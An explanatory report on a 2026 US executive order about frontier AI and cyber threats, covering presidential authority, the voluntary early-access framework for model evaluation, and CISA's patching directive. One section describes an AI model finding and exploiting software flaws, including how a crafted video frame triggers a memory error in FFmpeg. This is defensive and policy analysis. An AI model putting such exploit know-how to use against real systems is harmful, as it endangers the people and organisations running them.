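# US presidential executive orders on frontier AI and cyber threats: what they can establish and how they differ from legislation

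## Executive orders, statutes, regulations and the cyber problem

An executive order is a signed, published directive from the president of the United States to the executive branch, the part of the federal government that carries out the laws. It lets a president set policy without waiting for Congress. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which addresses the hacking abilities of advanced AI. The order requires federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences. It also invites AI developers to show the government their frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, before release. Developers can decline the invitation, while agencies must obey the order, because of where a president's authority comes from.

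### Where an order gets its force

Courts and Congress accept that the president can issue executive orders, although the Constitution does not mention them and no statute grants a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for members of Congress, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the powers that Article II of the Constitution gives the president, such as command of the armed forces, or on a power that Congress has delegated by statute.

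Harry Truman based his 1948 order desegregating the armed forces mainly on his constitutional authority as commander in chief. Congress did not pass the Civil Rights Act until 1964. Richards found that few domestic orders depend on the president's constitutional powers alone. Most draw on a statute, which presidents often name in the opening lines. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" without naming a statute. This wording is standard and does not make an order void, but it fits an order that places no compulsory duty on AI companies.

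A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. It can impose duties on private people directly, set penalties, and create and fund an agency. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a power a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out that process, and people affected by a regulation can sue if the agency ignores the process.

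Executive orders are drafted more privately, and the public has no formal part in the process. Under a procedure John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, then to the attorney general, who checks that it is legal, then to the Office of the Federal Register, which checks for typing errors, and then back to the president. Agencies comment along the way, often through three drafts. A president who skips a step faces no penalty, and Richards noted that presidents have issued significant orders without following the procedure.

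A presidential memorandum is also a directive to the executive branch, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a directive's substance determines its legal effect, whatever its title. The two forms differ mainly in their publication rules. The government must publish an executive order in the Federal Register, its official gazette, unless the order lacks general legal effect or binds only federal agencies and staff; it publishes a memorandum there only if the president decides that it has general legal effect. Trump has used both forms for AI. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in June, describes a memorandum that called for closer partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

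### From a statute to a duty on a company

A 2020 order on meat processing shows how a president can reach a private business. The Defense Production Act authorises the president to put defence-related contracts ahead of others and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress barred the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump signed an order finding that meat and poultry met these criteria. The order delegated the president's powers over food contracts to the secretary of agriculture and told the secretary to keep the processing plants running.

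Under that delegation, the secretary could write a rule requiring processors to fill certain contracts first. Processors covered by the rule would then have a legal duty to comply. The rule's authority would come from the order, and the order's from a statute passed by Congress, so if a court read the statute more narrowly than the president had, processors would no longer have that duty.

Without a statute of this kind, an executive order's effect usually stops inside the government. For example, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the change covers letters, press statements, websites and policy papers. The statutory definition of AI is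 unchanged because a president cannot amend a statute, so Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Companies may still use either term.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

The June 2026 order deals with a more serious matter, the speed at which AI models can now find software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is code or specially built input that takes advantage of the mistake. A patch corrects the faulty code, but it protects only machines where it has been installed.

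One vulnerability that the AI company Anthropic found with its model Claude Mythos Preview shows how small such a mistake can be. It was in FFmpeg, a software library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. In that table, 65,535 means that no slice owns the block yet. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so nobody noticed a problem. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so the last one is number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a real neighbouring block, writes data outside the memory it should be using, and crashes. The flaw had been open to attack since programmers reworked the code in 2010. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times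 without catching it.

Even so, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this vulnerability would be hard to turn from a crash into a working exploit. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the gap between finding a bug and building an exploit "has always slowed attackers", but models like Mythos have narrowed it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for known Firefox flaws, while the company's previous best model wrote two.

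Attackers and defenders want the same information, because knowledge of a flaw can be used to write either a patch or an exploit. Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically for hacking. They attributed its abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. A developer therefore cannot easily remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones, though it can control who uses the model and block some requests.

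Whether attackers or defenders gain from AI models that find software flaws depends on timing. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's makers do not know about it, and an N-day once it is known but many machines still lack the patch. Attackers can use either. Defenders have to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. Using a model to find flaws greatly speeds up only the first one or two of these steps. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

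Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, as people had feared, but later became a routine part of defence. This is only one precedent, and it comes from the company that makes the model. The same researchers warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Their argument explains why early access became the centre of the policy debate, because giving defenders a model a few weeks before anyone else helps if they can patch important systems in that time.

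### How Mythos reached the White House agenda

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. No law governed how Anthropic, a private company, chose which defenders got a head start.

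When the news came, the Trump administration had spent a year moving away from AI oversight. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by May 2026 White House officials were weighing an order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so Anthropic's restraint alone could not contain the problem.

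Trump rejected an early draft of the order with a 90-day review period over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the signed version asks for a month at most. The signed order does not name Mythos and refers only to "new national security considerations". The timing and reporting like that of Axios make a good case that Mythos was the trigger, though Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) more cautiously called the model's release "part of the motivation".

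### The agencies involved

Several federal bodies share responsibility for AI and cybersecurity, and their powers differ a good deal.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign communications intelligence and helps to protect classified systems. It belongs to the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
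- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory security instructions to civilian agencies. By June 2026, according to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut its staff by a third.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy among the agencies.
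- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals.
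- The Treasury Department would not normally appear on a list like this, but the order put it in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the finding and fixing of software flaws.

The order gives the export-control bureau no specific task. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, the bureau directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The bureau acted under export-control powers that predated the order and did not depend on it.

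### The main AI orders since 2023

Some prominent federal AI policies are not executive orders. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet for the June order, lists among Trump's earlier steps the July 2025 AI Action Plan and the March 2026 National Cyber Strategy, which are both policy documents. The main orders are as follows.

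- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered safety evaluations and reporting by developers of powerful models.
- 14 January 2025: Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on building AI data centres on federal land.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
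- 23 July 2025: Trump signed three orders, on AI exports, on ideological bias in models that agencies buy, and on faster approval of data centres.
- 24 November 2025: Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directed against differing state AI laws.
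- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on cyber defence and voluntary early access to frontier models.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signed "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence", on the government's name for AI.

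## What the June 2026 order says, clause by clause

Executive Order 14409 takes up three pages of the Federal Register. Section 1 states its purpose, sections 2 to 4 contain the instructions, and section 5 contains closing clauses similar to those in most recent executive orders. All the instructions go to federal officials or committees, not companies.

The instructions all use "shall", which makes them compulsory, but the verb that follows matters just as much. Anyone can check whether an official who "shall release" a directive has released one, whereas an official who "shall prioritize" a task can comply with very little visible effort. The dates in the table below come from the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and are based on counting the order's 30- and 60-day periods from the day of signing.

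| Clause | Who must act | By when | What the official must do | Who is left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body | 2 July 2026 | "Prioritize" the cyber defence of national security systems | The committee, which chooses the measures |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | 2 July | "Prioritize" the cyber defence of the department's own systems | The secretary, who chooses the measures |
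| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | "Release" Binding Operational Directives and other guidance; "facilitate access" to security tools | State and local authorities and infrastructure operators, who can decline the tools |
| 2(d) | Secretary of the Treasury | 2 July | "Form" the clearinghouse for software flaws | AI companies and infrastructure operators, who join only if they wish |
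| 2(e) | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | "Determine whether" existing grant programmes have money for AI tools that detect flaws | The director, who has no duty to award any |
| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 1 August 2026 | "Expand" hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | The director, who decides by how much |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director sets the threshold | 1 August | "Develop and maintain" a classified benchmark | Developers, who have no duty to submit a model |
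| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | "Design" a voluntary framework with developers | Developers, who can stay out of it |
| 3(c) | Nobody | None | No task: the clause rules out reading section 3 as authority for licensing | Developers |
| 4 | Attorney general | None | "Prioritize" enforcement of existing criminal laws | Prosecutors, who still choose their cases |

Section 2 covers federal computer systems in three clauses because no single official is responsible for them all. The Department of War is responsible for its own networks, and CISA's Binding Operational Directives apply only to civilian agencies. The order uses an existing statute's definition of national security systems, which covers those that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes. For military and national security systems, the order calls for "appropriate and expeditious action"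 but sets no minimum standard and does not require the officials to publish what they did.

CISA's task is more concrete, at least for the agencies that must obey its directives. For others, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, CISA must "facilitate" access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The dates do not quite fit together, because CISA's work was due on 2 July but the agencies had until 1 August to settle which models count as covered.

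The clearinghouse is supposed to keep teams from unknowingly duplicating each other's software scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. The order gives it no power to make a software company write a patch or a hospital install one. The choice of the Treasury to run it puzzled the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who would have expected CISA or NIST. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, they suggested that the choice may reflect Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy since Mythos.

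### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 drew most of the public attention. It first requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing how well AI models can hack. NIST has only a consulting role.

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that was dangerous in another way, such as being able to help someone make a pathogen, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. The Congressional Research Service saw this as part of a wider shift in federal policy. Biden's 2023 order addressed AI safety broadly, including whether models act in line with human values, while the June order concentrates on security against attack.

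The NSA's director then sets the threshold for a covered model. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. It is less clear who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. The sentence giving the decision to the NSA's director comes right after the one about setting the threshold, so it could refer only to that step, and a later clause lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis of the order, plausibly reads it as making the NSA responsible for both decisions.

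Because the tests are classified, developers may have trouble telling where the threshold is. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Linklaters warned in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* that developers might not know the precise threshold until the government had decided on their model.

The agencies must also design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Just Security points out that the order mentions no other group at this stage, so hospitals, banks and outside researchers have no guaranteed say in the rules. The order requires the agencies only to design the framework, and sets no date for it to start operating or minimum number of companies that must join.

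A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can together choose which trusted partners, meaning organisations outside the government, will get the model early.

Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, meant to protect the developer. They matter because a frontier model would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expected that developers might face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to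 find its weaknesses.

Much of this built on existing practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies made similar commitments in May 2026. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought section 3 would mainly add coordination between agencies to these arrangements. But it also changes who is in charge, because the earlier agreements were with a civilian standards body and the new threshold belongs to an intelligence agency.

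### When the 30 days run

The order measures the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which comes before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first of them. Many accounts of the order mistakenly measured the period from public release. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* described a system in which the government sees models "for thirty days before the models are released to the public". EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for universities, made the same mistake.

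Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October. Under the framework, the government could have the model from 1 September. If the banks and software companies spent three months using it to find and fix flaws, the public would get it on 1 January, four months after the government. Some of the organisations that would do the patching would therefore wait 30 days for the model, which affects whether a period of that length is useful.

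Some reporters read the clause correctly. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* placed the period before release to trusted partners. The Washington Times (2026) had noticed the same timing in the May draft, writing that the preview would come "ahead of release to partners, let alone the general public".

The words "up to" make 30 days the maximum and set no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and stay within the order's terms. The period depends on the developer's release plan, which section 3 gives no official the power to change.

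### What the order leaves undefined

The order does not define "trusted partner" or give criteria for choosing one. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who on balance supported the plan, acknowledged that this could let officials pick winners and losers, because a company without early access may be less prepared for new attacks. The White House said in its fact sheet that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but the order gives the government a part in selecting who gets a powerful model first, and it is hard to see how officials could do that without favouring some companies. Just Security reported that within a day of the signing, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the relevant agencies and position themselves for selection.

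The order also sets no limit on how long the partners' early access can last and no terms for a wider release afterwards. Just Security warned that the government and a developer could therefore keep a model within a small circle and never release it to the public. The wording allows this, but a developer can already keep a model private without an order, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The framework would at most make such an arrangement easier to organise and harder for outsiders to question.

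A third gap is that the order does not prescribe any next step if the government spends 30 days with a model and concludes that it is too dangerous to release. The order does not empower the government to block the release or require the developer to fix anything. This omission seems deliberate. On 20 May, before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that sources familiar with the draft expected it to postpone that question.

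The order also has smaller gaps. It sets no deadline for the government to tell a developer whether its model is covered, so the wait could outlast the 30-day period. It also leaves open whether the government must give up its access when the period ends or can arrange with the developer to keep it.

### The no-licensing clause

Both supporters and critics of the order often cite the last sentence of Section 3, which says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Licensing or preclearance would require developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

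This sentence is only an instruction about how to interpret section 3, though commentators have tended to treat it as a prohibition. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, wrote that the order "explicitly forbids" such a system, and Linklaters called the clause a "ban" that was legally effective, though a president could repeal it at any time. An agency that wanted to require licences could not cite section 3 as the source of its power, but the clause does not stop it from using a power it gets elsewhere. Section 5 reinforces this by preserving "the authority granted by law" to every department and agency. The clause therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models later in June.

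The clause also disclaims a power that section 3 never had. The order mentions the United States Code in only two places, to define national security systems and to list criminal laws for the attorney general to enforce. It names no statute as authority for section 3. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would have quickly stopped any attempt.

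Some AI orders do name a statute in their opening line. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, cites section 301 of title 3 of the United States Code. The same citation would not have helped the June 2026 order, because section 301 lets a president delegate presidential functions to other officials but gives no power over private companies.

The clause still has some practical value, because it gives developers a public statement of the president's intention and makes it awkward for an agency to claim that the order requires more. On paper, a company can refuse to take part without any penalty, but one that sells to the government or fears its displeasure may feel less free to refuse. People disagreed from the first day about how voluntary the order was. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by Lennett, said that it was voluntary and "does almost nothing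 to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Both could be right, because Sanders was describing the order's legal terms and Thierer was predicting how officials would use it. Only the later conduct of agencies and companies can test Thierer's prediction.

### The closing clauses

Section 5 contains language that is standard in executive orders. Readers tend to skip it, but it limits everything before it.

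The first limit is that officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". If an instruction conflicts with a statute, the statute prevails, and the order does not excuse an official who breaks it. The order also leaves in place the procedures agencies would otherwise have to follow, such as public notice and comment before issuing a regulation.

The same sentence makes the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money that Congress has approved. A president cannot create a budget by signing an order, so officials have to pay for the new work from funds they already have, if the law allows that use, or ask Congress for more. The Congressional Research Service found that the order relied on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. It was also unclear who would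 pay for the extra security services offered to states and local authorities under the order. An agency that achieves little can therefore blame a shortage of money without defying the president. The same constraint applies to grants, where the budget office's only task is to find out whether existing programmes have suitable funding.

Under another clause, the order does not create "any right or benefit" that a person could enforce against the government in court. A rural hospital that never hears from CISA cannot sue under the order to get the tools mentioned in it, and neither can a company that wanted to be a trusted partner and was passed over. The president can discipline or dismiss an official who ignores an instruction, and Congress can ask questions. People can still sue if an agency breaks a statute or violates the Constitution, because their right to do so does not come from the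 order.

Section 3 makes government access to a model subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, but a developer whose secrets leaked could not use the order to claim compensation. The developer would need another law or a separate agreement with the government, which a careful company would want in writing before handing over a model.

Section 5 also preserves the budget office's role in reviewing budgets, administrative proposals and legislation, so an agency cannot use the order to avoid that review. The last clause makes the Department of War pay for the order's publication.

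### Crimes committed with AI

Section 4 instructs the attorney general to prioritise enforcement against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer without authorisation, or to commit another crime during such a break-in. It names three laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main federal law against hacking, and the laws covering identity fraud and wire fraud (fraud committed by electronic communication).

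All three laws existed before the order, and section 4 does not change them. Only Congress can create a federal crime or raise its maximum penalty. Breaking into a hospital's records with the help of an AI model was the same offence on 1 June 2026 as on 3 June. One of the order's own examples is the use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to "unlawfully access data", and whether access is unlawful depends on the existing statutes.

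The Justice Department cannot pursue every case, so section 4's instruction to put AI-assisted hacking first could move investigators and lawyers away from other work. But the order sets no deadline or target number of cases, and it provides no extra funding. Section 4 is aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes. It places no new duty on a developer whose model a hacker misuses, although a developer that took part in a crime would be subject to the same laws as anyone else.

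### How 90 days became 30

The White House had considered stronger measures. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration also seemed to be considering requiring companies to share models with the government before general release. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas, and by late May officials had settled on a draft with voluntary measures.

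On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, it cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

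Reports based on unnamed sources gave much of the credit or blame to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who still had influence with the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that Sacks telephoned Trump on the Thursday morning, while Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, drawing on Politico, reports that he raised the industry's concerns on the Wednesday night. He reportedly argued that AI companies were already cooperating and that reviews could slow them down and help China. He also feared that a voluntary framework would one day become compulsory.

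Politico reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were among the order's opponents and that OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bessent was reportedly part of a White House faction that wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory. Some reports, however, said the cancellation happened because several chief executives could not attend and planned to send more junior people.

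Gizmodo published the leaked draft in full, so it can be compared with the signed order. The only change of substance is that the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Most of the other changes are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". The signed order also calls for consulting the secretary of commerce through NIST's director, whereas the draft named only the director. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, likewise found the signed text "nearly identical" to the version Politico published on 22 May.

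This casts doubt on some accounts of what the opponents won. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the cancelled version as stricter. Citing an unnamed source, it reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the no-licensing language, and that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework and the shorter window. But the leaked draft already contained the no-licensing clause, word for word, and a voluntary framework. If Sacks and Baasch won those points, they must have done so before the ceremony was cancelled.

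Axios also reported an agreement that the order should apply only to advanced models. The signed text contains no new wording to that effect, so any such limit would depend on where the NSA's director set the threshold.

The cut to 30 days addressed one of the industry's complaints. A company that gave the government 90 days could fall behind a competitor that gave it none, and Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that this was a real disadvantage. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. At that pace, a model's successor could be ready before its 90-day review ended. It was also uncertain whether the government had enough staff to test every model.

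The signed order did little to address Sacks's other complaint, that a voluntary system might become compulsory. It kept the classified benchmark, the NSA's threshold and the government's part in choosing partners. The compromise seems to have given opponents a shorter delay and let Bessent's side keep the review system. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, after discussions with Sacks and White House staff the day before.

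### Later directives

No later order appears to have amended Executive Order 14409. Three days after signing it, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the Congressional Research Service treats as a companion document. The memorandum directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI, partly to support the order's aims. It adds tasks for the government but does not change the voluntary framework.

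The September order on the term "super intelligence" did not change the June order's scope either, because it did not amend the legal definition of AI. Stanciuc reported that existing rules, contracts and grants are also exempt from the new wording.

On 4 October Trump announced on social media a "Super Intelligence Force" to be led by a group that includes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the force is supposed to coordinate the government's work on AI, but Trump did not say what powers it would have. The announcement did not move any of the June order's tasks to the force, so the Treasury, the NSA and CISA remained responsible for the framework.

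## What an order can require of federal agencies, and what agencies did

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 directs officials who work for the president, so it has a stronger legal basis than the invitation to AI developers in section 3. The Constitution vests the executive power in the president and requires the president to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The president can also dismiss the heads of the departments that the order names. But an order cannot give those departments new money or legal powers. It can specify which existing power an official should use first, by what date and for what purpose.

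### Directives to civilian agencies

CISA's power to issue Binding Operational Directives comes from a federal information security statute that Congress rewrote in 2014. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that section 3553 of title 44 of the United States Code authorises the secretary of homeland security to issue directives that implement the budget office's security policies. Section 3554 requires agencies to follow them. An agency that ignores a directive therefore breaks a statute as well as defying the president.

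CISA issued BOD 26-04, "Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk", on 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the order and three weeks before the deadline. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had said the week before that a directive would set out what agencies must do to carry out the order, according to The Record's *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*.

CISA probably did not write the new directive from scratch in eight days. In a 2021 directive, it started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used, and told agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. The new directive revokes the 2021 directive and a 2019 directive on internet-connected systems, and consolidates their patching rules, according to ExecutiveGov.

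The urgency of a patch now depends on four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attacker control the whole machine or only part of it?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw with a standard identification number, and each agency works out the first for itself. If attackers are already using an automated exploit to take full control of public login servers, an agency with such a server must patch it first. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes a three-day deadline for the most urgent cases. The same flaw on a machine with no outside connection can wait longer. CISA intends agencies to put off low-risk patches because their staff cannot install everything at once.

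The directive is meant to get flaws patched before attackers exploit them, and CISA cites attackers' use of AI as a reason to patch faster. But the directive helps only once a patch exists, and the catalogue lists only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If an attacker's AI model wrote a new exploit overnight, the flaw might not appear in the catalogue for days. Until it did, whether the patch was treated as urgent would depend on the answers to the other three questions.

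Enforcement is fairly weak. Under the 2021 directive, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* noted. Nobody fines a slow agency, but the budget office can press it when reviewing its spending plans, and the White House can press its head.

Private firms and state governments have no duty to follow these directives, so a rural hospital, for example, can choose whether to adopt the federal patching rules. AFCEA, an association for military and government technology specialists, reported that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local partners and infrastructure operators to adopt the same measures.

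### Military and intelligence systems

The same statute makes the secretary of defence and the director of national intelligence responsible for national security systems and certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate. In January 2022 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 8, which let the NSA's director issue binding directives for national security systems. A president's orders can therefore cover almost every federal network, but the president has to act through several officials.

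CISA published its directive on its website, but the order let the military and national security bodies keep their measures private, so outsiders can check much less of their work.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the companion memorandum of 5 June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directs the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The instruction binds officials, so it would affect developers only when they tried to sell models to these agencies.

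### Budgets, hiring and grants

The Office of Management and Budget reviews agencies' spending requests before they go to Congress, so it can tell departments to prioritize cybersecurity. But Congress decides how much money agencies get and often what they can spend it on. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided, and knowingly doing so is a crime.

GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Any analyst the Treasury assigns to it therefore has to come from other work, unless Congress later pays for a replacement.

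The president has more freedom to change hiring rules, because Congress has long let presidents regulate entry to the civil service. The order directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, to expand cybersecurity hiring routes in the US Tech Force, a programme that began in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for limited terms. The order doesn't set a number of recruits, so the office could comply by opening a route that few people use. A faster hiring route also doesn't provide money for salaries.

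CISA's shrinking staff is a more serious problem. The administration had already cut the agency's workforce by a third when it gave CISA a part in the directives, the clearinghouse, the benchmark and the voluntary framework. An expanded hiring programme might eventually replace some of the lost specialists, but it could not have done so before the order's 30- and 60-day deadlines.

The grants task is weaker still, because the budget office could complete it by finding that no existing programme had suitable money. Each programme's statute limits who can apply and what the money can buy. The order does not require the office to publish its finding, so outsiders would learn that it had found suitable money only when an agency invited applications or changed its grant terms.

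### How purchasing rules reach suppliers

An order can affect private companies indirectly through what the government buys. Agencies can require suppliers to meet security conditions, and a company that dislikes the conditions can give up the sale without breaking any law. For a company with large federal contracts, that may not feel like much of a choice. (Excluding a supplier as a security risk is a different and harsher power, with its own statutes.)

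BOD 26-04 applies to agencies, but it reaches suppliers through their contracts. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, by lawyers at Wiley, explains that CISA also told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate agency systems. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the directive binds a contractor only where a contract requires compliance.

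Cloud companies have less room to negotiate. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services before agencies use them, responded to the directive within a week. It announced on 16 June that matching rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities would become mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). An instruction to civil servants will thus lead, in about six months, to a requirement for private companies that want to sell them cloud services.

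Two earlier orders covered software suppliers more broadly, and their history shows how easily a president can remove such conditions. Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in 2021, after Russian hackers had entered several departments through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. The order led the budget office to require attestations, signed statements that a supplier follows secure development practices. A supplier that knowingly lied could face prosecution or a lawsuit, but the government had few routine ways to check the statements.

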